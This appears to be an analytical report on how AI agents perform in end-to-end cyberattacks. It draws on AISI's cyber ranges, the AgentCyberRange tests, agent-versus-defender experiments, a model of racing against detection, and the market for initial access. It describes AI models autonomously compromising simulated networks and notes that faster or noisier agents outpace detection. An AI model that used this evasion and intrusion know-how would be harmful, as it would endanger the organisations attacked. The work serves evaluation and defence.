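The difference comes entirely from the runs that failed. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three full runs account for 96 of them. That leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each, while the model predicts 12. No constant chance of failure per step would give an average that high. A failed run completes between 0 and 31 steps, and with a constant chance of failure it is more likely to end early than late, because every run faces the early steps and only some reach the late ones.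 The average for failed runs therefore can't be above 15.5.

| Model | Full runs | Average steps, all runs | Average steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (first results) | 2 of 10 | about 22 | about 20 |

All three models are above the limit, which suggests that they failed more often later in the chain. The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest this. At a constant failure rate, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the whole chain in about two runs out of ten, but Opus 4.6 completed it in none.

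One explanation is that a few steps in the middle or later part of the attack are hard. Suppose 31 of the 32 steps never fail and the nineteenth works 30% of the time. Three runs in ten would finish, the others would stop after 18 steps, and the average across all runs would be 22.2 steps. This would be the clearest case of the weakest-link argument, because perfecting the nineteenth step would raise the success rate from 30% to 100%, while improving any other step would have no effect. But the unfinished runs could just as well average 18 steps by stopping at various points between step 8 and step 28.

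The token limit is another possible explanation. In the compounding model, a run ends when something goes irreversibly wrong, whereas an agent in The Last Ones can keep trying until it runs out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more. Some of the failed runs may just have been slow, which would also make them stop late. An attacker could keep such runs going by paying for more tokens.

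Even when a model clearly stalls, as GLM-5.2 did after step 11, the curve doesn't show why. AISI notes that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may be unable to keep planning for that long. A missing skill would be a weak phase in the usual sense, while a planning limit would affect every phase, later ones more than earlier ones.

Ten runs are too few to decide between these explanations. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to a success rate per step of 92% to 98.7%. The average for seven failed runs can easily be off by three or four steps, which is enough to bring Mythos Preview back under the limit of 15.5. More runs would help, as would a list of the step at which each run stopped. Testers could also start some runs halfway along the chain. If an agent that rarely reaches step 19 does well when it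 starts at step 20, the obstacle is confined to one part of the chain.

### Stuck before the industrial controls

Cooling Tower shows more clearly how one weak part can hide a model's ability on the rest. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. GPT-5.5 also failed there, according to The Decoder. The tests therefore showed very little about how either model would handle the industrial controls.

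A model that never completes a whole attack may still be able to do most of the steps. Suppose a model completes six of the seven steps 95% of the time each and never completes the other one. It finishes 0% of its runs. If a small improvement lets it complete the seventh step 40% of the time, it finishes 29%. To the testers, the ability to attack power stations may look new, although the model could already do six of the seven steps. Something like this may have happened when full runs rose from none to three in ten with the newer checkpoint, but AISI has not published which steps improved.

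The weakest-link argument holds in this example, since doing six steps well achieves nothing without the seventh. But the failed test offers little reassurance, because a person who can do the IT part could then hand over to the model, and an attacker who already has a way into the control system may not need the IT part.

### Breaking in and spreading

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes the break-in that AISI's ranges leave out. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built two sets of tests in mid-2026 and ran six AI systems on them.

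The first set has 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Of the flaws, 18 were previously undisclosed, 56 were public, and the researchers inserted the other 36. The agent gets only the application's address and has up to 150 actions to find and exploit as many flaws as it can. The second set has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the attack. The agent gets the address of an entry point, has to break in there, and then tries to take over as much of the network as it can within 500 actions and two hours. Some of the networks have antivirus software or a simulated defender.

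GPT-5.5 did best on both.

| GPT-5.5 | Average of three tries | Solved in at least one try | Average with the most detailed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in web applications | 16% | 28% | 33% |
| Targets inside networks | 32% | 44% | 46% |

The second row probably shows the share of machines taken over, since Liu and colleagues checked each machine separately and the percentages match 13, 18 and 19 out of 41. It does not mean that GPT-5.5 completed a third of the networks. The best agents took over nearly every machine in some networks but got no further than the entry point in others. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 15% on each set, though the researchers excluded 12 network runs in which it refused to continue.

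The web score of 16% makes breaking in look harder than it is, because it is measured against all 110 flaws and an attacker needs only one. Over three tries, GPT-5.5 found at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. That share is too high for the chance of initial access, since not every flaw lets an attacker into the server.

Liu and colleagues gave the agents hints to find out which steps held them back, a method not used in the AISI ranges. When they told the agents which pages of an application contained flaws, the success rate rose by up to 22 percentage points. Telling them the type of flaw as well helped less. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right page, before exploitation could start. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws that were two interactions (such as logging in and opening a menu) away from the start page, and 11% of those that were six away.

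Inside the networks, a map was of limited use to several of the agents, and more specific hints about the weaknesses helped more. Without those hints, agents spent much of their effort on machines with nothing to exploit, and they often failed to use what they had already obtained. In one network, agents had to take over the company's internal wiki, find a password there for the code repository, and read another application's code to discover a new flaw in it. They got into the wiki but didn't search it properly. None of the six systems solved this case, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, so specialised software didn't overcome this bottleneck as it had overcome the one in Incalmo.

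This failure occurred between phases. The agents could exploit a wiki and could use a stolen password when they had one, but they were weak at recognising that the result of one phase was what they needed for the next. A risk model that multiplies scores from separate tests would leave out this weakness and overestimate the attacker's chance of success.

Repeated tries helped GPT-5.5 less than they would have if every target were equally hard and the three tries were independent. Under those assumptions, an average success rate of 16% would become 41% after three tries, and 32% would become 68%. The actual figures were 28% and 44%. GPT-5.5 could probably break into some targets on most tries and others almost never. Still, a second try sometimes helped. In one run GPT-5.5 attacked a server with a standard hacking tool and failed, and in another it wrote its own exploit and got in.

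GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and the two-hour limit and the decoys are likely reasons it looks weaker here. Almost three quarters of the machines in these networks were useless to the attacker, which makes them more like the furniture wholesaler's office than a network where nearly everything matters to the attack would be.

### From some runs to all of them

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol much more at whole attacks than at single skills. Irregular tests single skills and also runs ten long scenarios in which a model has to plan an operation, carry it out and recover from its mistakes. In these scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged a 27% success rate, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten. The gains on single-skill tests were smaller, for instance from 94% to 100% for attacks on simulated networks.

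Compounding can explain how modest gains on single tasks double performance on long ones. If a scenario needs five exploitation tasks in a row, Sol's 85% success rate per task would give it a 44% chance of completing the scenario, while GPT-6 Astra's 100% would guarantee completion. The scenarios probably require less evasion than exploitation, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evasion, and an average of 59% would be hard to reach if every scenario included an evasion task of typical difficulty.

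AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a much harder range, a network with stronger security and no attack route planted by the designers. An agent in The Last Ones can assume that a route exists because somebody put one there, but Zero Energy might have had none.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the Zero Energy range, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company keeps its office, management and research systems in three separate domains, each with its own accounts and administrators. It runs antivirus-type protection on its machines, signs or encrypts internal traffic, and requires administrators to work from a dedicated computer. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British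 government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. The agent starts with a network connection and no passwords. To succeed, it has to recover the research domain's main administrator password in its stored, scrambled form, which would give it control of the Windows machines in that domain.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage this. GPT-6.2 Astra did it in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 of the runs it finished, and that a technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours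 and cost $429.

Twelve successes in a row are much more informative than three in ten. If the true success rate were below 78%, a run of twelve would happen less than one time in twenty. To succeed 78% of the time on a chain as long as The Last Ones, an agent would have to complete each step more than 99% of the time or be very good at recovering from failed steps. Recovery fits AISI's description better, because the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones didn't work. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

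The change from no successes to all successes within one generation of models is also consistent with removing a single bottleneck. Zero Energy has no known path, so an agent that can't do original security research may make no progress, however good it is at everything else. Once it can do that research, the rest of the chain may be routine. This is a guess from the pattern of results, since a general gain in reliability could produce a similar jump.

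A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems directly, so they didn't have to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, a step AISI had meant to include in the test. AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise, and plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately in the next version. The mistake probably doesn't explain the result by itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range too.

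Zero Energy was easier than a well-run company in other ways. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections, including a feature that guards stored passwords, because they worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services and no employees using it. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so a criminal using the public versions would face refusals and monitoring that the test left out. However, AISI considers the results a minimum, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper might have improved them.

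Anthropic's newer models are harder to place on this scale. The research group Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. Anthropic reported that two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its own cyber tests. The tests it highlights mostly measure how well models find and exploit software flaws, so strong scores are weak evidence that a model can carry out a long attack. In December AISI said it expected to run other companies' models on its hardest ranges.

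### The two ends of the chain

The Last Ones covers more of the attack chain than Zero Energy, which stops at the administrator's password and leaves out the theft. Neither range requires the agent to get in from the internet, sell what it steals or negotiate a ransom. Neither has a security team that responds, and the agent in The Last Ones loses nothing by setting off an alert. Liu and colleagues included some defenders, and the attacking agents often gave themselves away.

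So the results mainly concern the middle of the chain. In the earlier ransomware example, the group's two middle phases each worked half the time. If an agent never failed in those phases, 4 attempts in 100 would earn money instead of 1, the same gain the group got from raising its success at exploitation from 20% to 80%.

The saving in labour would be slightly larger. At ten hours of human work per phase, the group needed 1,350 hours for each payment. With an agent doing the middle phases, people would spend 1,000 hours on 100 break-in attempts and 200 hours negotiating with 20 victims. This would bring in four payments, at 300 hours each. More than 80% of the remaining work would be breaking in, a phase that AgentCyberRange tested but AISI's ranges did not include.

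Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, cautioned that Zero Energy did not show AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security he and his colleagues commonly see. A test without defenders may be fairly realistic for a company like the wholesaler, where an alert may go unread all weekend.

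## Is avoiding detection still the weak phase?

The newest models have improved least at evasion, and GPT-6 Astra managed it only about half the time in Irregular's tests. Defenders can notice an intruder at any point between the first scan and the last copied file, so the risk of detection builds up for as long as the attack lasts. An attacker can reduce this risk by hiding better or by finishing sooner. But they never get past detection for good, as they would a password check, so evasion is not a single phase at which an attacker with this agent might lose about half of all attempts.

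### The defender's dilemma and the attacker's dilemma

The defender's dilemma is that one missed flaw can let an attacker in. Suppose the furniture wholesaler keeps each of its forty internet-facing machines free of usable flaws 99% of the time. If the flaws are independent, at least one machine will still have a usable flaw about 33% of the time.

Once the attacker is inside, the odds can shift in the defenders' favor, because one noticed action can undo the whole intrusion. This is called the attacker's dilemma. If an attack takes 32 steps and the defenders have a 3% chance of noticing each one, they notice at least one step 62% of the time.

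The attacker's dilemma applies only if the company records what happens on its network, a person or program recognises the attack in those records, and the response removes the attacker completely before the damage is done. If the company cleans one machine but the attacker has a password that works on another, the attack goes on.

How long an attacker must stay hidden also depends on its aim. A ransomware group needs to stay hidden only until it encrypts the files, because the ransom note then reveals the attack. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to stay hidden for the whole year, so poor evasion is a much bigger problem for the spy.

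### A race against the defenders

A simple model treats an intrusion as a race. Suppose that detection followed by an effective response arrives at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that an attack lasting T hours finishes first is

S(T) = e^(−λT)

At a detection rate of 0.1 per hour, a 20-hour attack goes unnoticed 14% of the time and a 2-hour attack 82% of the time. If the 2-hour attack is five times as noisy, that falls to 37%. If it is ten times as noisy, it falls to 14%, the same as for the 20-hour attack.

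So an agent that gets faster at other phases also becomes harder to stop. Suppose that exploring and moving through the network takes 10 of the 20 hours, and AI cuts this to one hour. The chance of escape rises from 14% to 33%, even though the agent is no better at hiding. This is a problem for the weakest-link argument, which assumes that progress elsewhere leaves the weak phase as weak as before. However, only time saved on the victim's network counts. Writing an exploit in an hour instead of a month doesn't reduce the attacker's exposure if the work is done on the attacker's own computer.

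Results from AISI's Zero Energy range show how large the effect could be. The median run took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the invented detection rate of 0.1 per hour, that reduction would raise the chance of avoiding detection from about 1% to 21%. This is only an illustration, because nobody was trying to detect either model.

Whether noise cancels the gain from speed depends on how the attacker is detected. If an analyst looks through the logs now and then, the risk grows with the length of the attack. With an automated rule that reacts to repeated failed logins, the risk depends on the number of actions, so an agent that does the same things ten times faster sets it off just as many times. Speed can still help that agent because defenders need time to respond. If they need an hour, an alert in the last hour of a T-hour attack comes too late, so the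 attacker is effectively exposed for only T − 1 hours.

| Attack | Detections per hour | Escapes if the response is immediate | Escapes if the response takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0.1 | 14% | 15% |
| 2 hours | 0.1 | 82% | 90% |
| 2 hours, five times as noisy | 0.5 | 37% | 61% |
| 2 hours, ten times as noisy | 1.0 | 14% | 37% |

The delay makes almost no difference to the slow attack, but it more than doubles the odds of the noisiest fast one.

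Better detection, by contrast, works best against slow attacks. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report mainly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances. In the race model, doubling the detection rate cuts the 20-hour attack's chance of escape from 14% to 2%, but cuts the 2-hour attack's chance only from 82% to 67%. They also expect agents to make attacks much faster, which would weaken their case for detection unless responses speed up as well.

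### Agents that set off alarms

The AgentCyberRange tests suggest that agents are noisy. Liu and colleagues placed honeypots in some of their simulated networks. No legitimate user needs these decoy systems, so anyone who connects to one is suspect. On some networks, simulated defenders reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. The agents repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs, though they could adapt when antivirus software removed one of their programs.

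Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and they didn't score stealth. They told the agents to "iterate aggressively" and explained that reaching many machines would usually earn more than fully controlling one. Because the test rewarded speed and coverage, the agents' noisy behavior is weak evidence about how quiet they could be if an attacker asked them to avoid detection.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a more realistic target. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to attack a test copy of its cloud research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live platform. The attacks started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in model costs.

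A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic. Whether a company detects such an agent could therefore depend on the monitoring it uses. AISI doesn't say when the alerts occurred, so the exercise doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the agent before it reached the data.

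### Tests against active defenders

In two 2026 studies led by Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, AI agents attacked networks while other AI agents defended them. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one that Alias Robotics makes. On the larger networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start.

The earlier study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), compared attacks with and without a defender. On a simulated company network with no defender, the agent took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in about four hours. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attack took 12 hours and reached six machines, but the agent still gained control of the company's accounts. The smaller defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it then locked itself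 out of its own computer, and the attacker took 11 machines in under five hours.

On a second network, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out after 48 minutes, before it had taken any machines. Without a defender, the attacker eventually took over the whole network, but this required about 48 hours over several sessions, and it took only 3 of 15 machines in the first session of about four hours. The defended attack ended after seven hours, so the comparison is limited evidence for detection. The smaller defender also lost no machines on this network, even though much of its monitoring was in the wrong place, because strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out.

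Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran one-hour attacks on simpler networks. On one with 30 machines, a defender that controlled every machine reduced the number of targets the attacker captured from 20 to none. It did this by blocking traffic so thoroughly that nobody could reach the servers. A real company couldn't do this, because its customers and staff need to reach its servers.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) then tested 20 attacks on the two larger networks, with the attacking agents instructed to imitate five well-known state-linked groups. In the 13 runs with a recorded detection time, defenders took between eight minutes and two hours to notice the attacker, with a median of about 30 minutes. In four other runs, they never noticed it.

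These detection times were a poor guide to who would win. On the company network, defenders detected the attacker in seven of ten runs, yet Balassone and colleagues count all ten as wins for the attacker. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and that defender still lost every machine. On the other network they count no attacker wins, even though one defender never noticed the attack. The scoring is a little uneven. The attacker took two machines in one run on each network, but the researchers scored the company network run as a win for the attacker and the other as a win for the defender, whose session had ended before the break-in. The overall pattern doesn't depend on those two runs.

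The outcome depended more on how well the network's parts were separated and whether the defender had changed the default passwords on its security tools in advance. In the race model, λ counts only detections that lead to an effective response. On the company network, defenders often detected the attacker within an hour, but the rate of effective responses was close to zero.

The attacking agents made little effort to hide, but they still won on the company network. None used the traditional evasion techniques that the researchers looked for, although several were imitating groups known for stealth. So poor evasion need not be an agent's bottleneck when the defender can't remove an attacker after an alert. The researchers tested no attacker stronger than Opus 4.6, which is now an old model, and ran each combination of imitated group, network and defender only once.

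### Speed at the price of noise

Real attackers seem to be making the trade described in the race model. In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group judged that the AI attack frameworks criminals and spies have begun to use "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*. The frameworks leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google has deployed detection rules for one of the most popular frameworks.

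Noisy attacks are probably overrepresented in this evidence. Google learns about attacks by investigating incidents, tracking known groups and monitoring its own services, so it is less likely to see an agent that hides well. Google expects agents to get stealthier as the frameworks and the models behind them improve.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues give reasons to think avoiding detection will get easier. Agents can behave differently in each attack, so recognising one attack may help defenders less with the next. Companies increasingly run their own agents, which makes a hostile one harder to pick out. An attacker may also use models from several providers, so that no single provider sees enough of the attack to recognise it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect these effects but have not measured them, and they stress how little anyone knows about what agent-run attacks look like to defenders.

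They also worry that many simultaneous attacks could overwhelm the people who respond. Alerts from one attack would then help hide the others. Suppose a security team can investigate 50 alerts a day and normally gets 50. If AI attacks raise that to 500 and the team can't tell which alerts matter, it investigates one in ten. A detection rate of 0.1 an hour falls to 0.01, and a 20-hour attack goes undetected 82% of the time, as often as a 2-hour attack did before.

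### How fast do real defenders respond?

There seems to be no good count of how many organisations could stop an intruder within hours. The closest evidence comes from Mandiant's investigations of breaches in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and outsiders alerted them in the rest.

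If detection occurred at a constant rate, a median of 14 days would mean about 0.002 detections an hour. Evasion would then hardly be an obstacle, because a 20-hour attack would go undetected 96% of the time and a week-long one 71% of the time.

This overstates the attackers' chances. When security software stops an intruder in the first few minutes, the victim has little reason to call in Mandiant, so defenders' quickest successes are probably missing from the data. According to Mandiant, the recent rise also came largely from attackers who stayed hidden for long periods, often in devices at the edge of the network that lack standard monitoring.

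A single response rate is misleading because companies differ so much. Suppose half of them respond at a rate of 0.2 an hour and the other half never do. The average is still 0.1, but a 20-hour attack now escapes 51% of the time instead of 14%, almost always at the companies that never respond. A 2-hour attack escapes 84% of the time. Being slow and noisy is then less of a handicap than the average rate suggests for a criminal who will take money from anyone, but more of one for a spy who needs to get into one well-defended ministry.

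Attackers had also found ways to save time without AI agents. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access to another group, often one that uses ransomware. According to Kutscher, the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. At a detection rate of 0.1 an hour, defenders would have a 55% chance of ending the attack during an eight-hour wait, but almost no chance during a 22-second one.

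Defenders are slowest at making decisions. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes an AI system for defending networks, notes that companies have already automated alerts and simple responses. People still judge which alerts are real and choose the best remedy. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, argues in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that defenders will have to use agents too or risk falling behind.

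Letting agents make these decisions would shorten the delay that favours fast attackers, but a wrong decision can do damage quickly. In one of Balassone and colleagues' runs, the defending agent detected the attacker within 21 minutes but also caused five incidents itself by tightening security too aggressively.

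## Can attackers route around their weak phases?

The main objection to the weakest-link argument is that attackers can avoid their weak phases. They can change technique, buy access or tools, have a person do the part that AI can't, pick a weaker target, or settle for an aim that takes fewer phases. So a phase where AI is weak limits attackers only if all their good options include it. The objection is strongest for initial access, which brokers sell for an average of under $500 by one estimate, and weakest for collecting payment, which extortionists can't skip.

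### Attack trees

The attack trees that Haga, Meland and Sindre combined with the kill chain show an attacker's alternatives. The cryptographer Schneier (1999) used a safe as his example in *Attack Trees*. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation, and any one of these is enough (an OR branch). But a thief who wants to overhear the combination must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud (an AND branch).

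With Schneier's invented prices, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the thief switches to a $60,000 method, presumably threats. The $60,000 increase in the bribe therefore makes opening the safe only $40,000 more expensive.

Schneier applied the same reasoning to PGP, a program that encrypts email. An attacker has little reason to break an encryption key when it is much easier to record the passphrase as the user types it, yet people worried about the length of PGP's keys.

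The kill chain is an attack tree with only AND branches. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), the more realistic shape is an "OR-of-ANDs". Everything on a path must work, but the attacker needs only one path. This changes the limit that the weakest-link argument sets. If an attacker picks one chain for each attempt, then

P(end-to-end success) ≤ max over available chains (lowest phase probability in the chain)

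The original argument applies when an attacker has only one chain available. If there are several, a phase that fails half the time doesn't limit an attacker who has a good chain that avoids it.

### Two ways in

Suppose a group's own exploits get it into a target 10% of the time, and everything after that, including getting paid, works 20% of the time. The group then succeeds in 2% of attempts. If it instead buys access that works 90% of the time, it succeeds in 18%.

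| | Own exploit | Bought access |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 18% |
| AI raises exploitation to 50% | 10% | 18% |
| AI raises the later phases to 40% | 4% | 36% |
| AI does both | 20% | 36% |

Better exploitation makes the group five times as successful if it relies on its own exploits, but doesn't help if it already buys access. Better later phases double the success rate in both cases. If the group tries its own exploit whenever bought access fails, as SaferAI's OR rule allows, better exploitation raises its success rate only from 18.2% to 19%.

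Substitution therefore makes AI less valuable in phases that attackers can replace and more valuable in phases they can't. When AI doubles the odds of the later phases, the group with weak exploits gains 2 percentage points and the buyer gains 18.

### Changing technique

Attackers seem to switch methods when defences improve. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) examined adverts by initial access brokers, the criminals who break into networks and sell the way in. On one forum, brokers mostly offered direct remote-desktop access in 2024, but by late 2025 they focused more on a web-based version of the same service. Rapid7 thinks this is because companies had got better at protecting or removing the direct kind, though it inferred this from the adverts without asking the sellers.

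One substitute can also help with several weak phases. According to ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), an intruder who logs in with a valid password triggers no malware alert, and standard monitoring often can't distinguish the intruder from an employee in a new location. Buying a password therefore gives a group whose agent is bad at evasion both a way in and a login that is harder to detect, but it won't hide what the agent does next.

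Substitution can also make a clever new technique of little use. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) discusses researchers who found a way to make European card terminals accept a card without the right PIN. Criminals had little reason to use it, because the same terminals accepted American cards that had no PIN protection. Similarly, an AI that invents new exploits may add little for criminals whose old methods still work.

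### Buying access

Stolen logins are very cheap. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports median prices of $5 and $7 in two markets for compromised online accounts. Most of these accounts belong to individuals, and working access to a company costs more. The prices below come from ZeroFox, except for the top row.

| What the buyer gets | Typical price |
|---|---|
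| Access to one victim's online accounts | $5–7 (median) |
| Basic remote access to a company network | $100–2,000 |
| An ordinary user's account on the network | $500–5,000 |
| A main administrator's account | about $8,200 (average) |
| Access to a large company or critical sector | $50,000–100,000 or more |

Buying access can let an attacker skip more than the break-in. Someone who buys a main administrator's account doesn't have to gain administrator rights and can probably skip much of the lateral movement. About a third of the offers in Rapid7's sample that stated a level of access were for this kind of account.

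Average prices for access vary widely between sources. Rapid7 found an average asking price of $113,275 in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier, but it had added two forums to its sample. One had extremely high prices, and the other averaged about $6,400. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reported that 39% of offers in the earlier sample cost between $500 and $1,000. The security company Darkweb IQ estimates that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. ZeroFox gives the same starting figure for the cheaper kinds of access, so the two estimates probably share a source. There seems to be a large cheap market and a small expensive one, and the average depends on which one a researcher samples.

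Sellers offered access thousands of times in 2025. ZeroFox counted about 1,950 public offers. Darkweb IQ's monthly counts of privately offered access, published in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), add up to nearly 8,900.

These prices limit how much a buyer can save when AI makes break-ins cheaper. A group that succeeds 18% of the time needs between five and six purchases for each ransom it collects, which cost about $2,400 in total at $439 each. The median ransom in 2025 was nearly $60,000, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, citing figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Free exploits that worked as often as bought access would therefore save the group about 4% of its income. The saving would be much larger for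 a group that pays $8,200 for administrator accounts, since at the same success rate it would spend about $45,000 per ransom.

Access also seems to be a small expense overall. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, less than 2% of the roughly $820 million it traced in ransoms. The true percentage is probably higher, because Chainalysis can't identify every payment and some brokers take a share of the proceeds. Many ransomware groups also break in themselves and pay no broker.

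A group that buys access can still benefit from AI's progress at exploitation, because brokers can use AI too. Darkweb IQ attributes the falling price of access partly to automation and AI-assisted tools, along with a large supply of stolen passwords. But once access costs a few hundred dollars, even a much better exploit would save the group little money.

### Giving a phase to a person

Ransomware gangs divided the phases of an attack among specialists long before they had AI agents. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti ransomware group, describes the usual arrangement. Operators, who are typically salaried, write the ransomware and run the payment site. Affiliates license the ransomware for a fee or a percentage of the ransom. They typically handle the negotiation too, and are also associated with lateral movement and data theft. Brokers may sell them access to victims' networks.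 Such a group could use an agent that can do only some of these jobs and have people do the rest. Some campaigns have since divided work between people and AI.

The cost of this depends heavily on where in the chain the person works. In the earlier ransomware example, a person doing the break-ins has to work on all 100 attempts, while a person negotiating deals with only five victims. A person can therefore fill in cheaply for agents that are weak at the last phase, but if agents are weak at the first, human labor remains most of the cost.

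If agents brought in more victims than the negotiators could handle, the group could hire more people, but a larger group costs more to run and has more members for the police to find.

### Choosing weaker targets

Small companies are somewhat easier to attack. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. An attacker who switches from the larger group to the smaller one therefore reaches that stage 66% of the time instead of 54%, which is only about 1.2 times as often. Small companies also usually can't pay as large a ransom.

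A group would do better to choose targets by weakness than by size, but many weaknesses can't be seen from outside. A scan may show that the furniture wholesaler has an outdated server, but not whether its backups are offline or its owner would pay a ransom.

Cormac Herley, the Microsoft researcher who co-wrote the study of money mules, worked out how serious this problem is. According to Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, attackers who want money must make a profit on average, after paying for failed attempts and for the search for victims. Suppose a fraction d of targets is worth attacking, and the attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to pay off. Then the attacker needs some visible sign that is at least

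T / d

times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the sign must be 500 times as common. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. The problem also gets worse quickly as good targets become rarer. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that a tenfold drop in their frequency can reduce the number of victims found a thousandfold.

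Florêncio and Herley had used similar reasoning to explain why most careless people never get hacked. In one survey, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet fewer than 5% of users have an account hijacked each year. Suppose that 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as their password, and that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. An attacker who tries a million people gets into one account. If a hundred attackers try this, they all get into the same account and have to share the money.

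Some bank customers have weak passwords, such as their dog's name, but an attacker can't tell which customers without researching everybody. An attacker who works at scale faces the average defence of all customers, so careless people are safe as long as enough others are careful. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence, after Varian's "total effort" case. They apply the argument to attackers who want money from any consumer they can reach, and explicitly exclude those who want a particular victim. Companies are also easier to research one by one than millions of bank customers.

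AI could weaken this protection. If research cost one cent per person, researching a million people would cost $10,000, far too much for one account. But if AI could find half of the dogs' names and half of the usernames, the same $10,000 would open 2,500 accounts at $4 each. The thief would still have to get past the bank's fraud checks. Cheaper attacks also lower T in Herley's formula. If a group can afford for only one attack in 200 to pay off, the sign needs to be only 50 times as common among good targets.

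A ransomware group can also check for weaknesses after it gets into a network. If one company in five has no usable backups and access to each company costs $439, the group would on average spend about $2,200 on access and search five networks to find one such company. Agents are already good at much of that searching, so this may be the most practical way for AI to help attackers find weak targets.

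### Settling for a simpler crime

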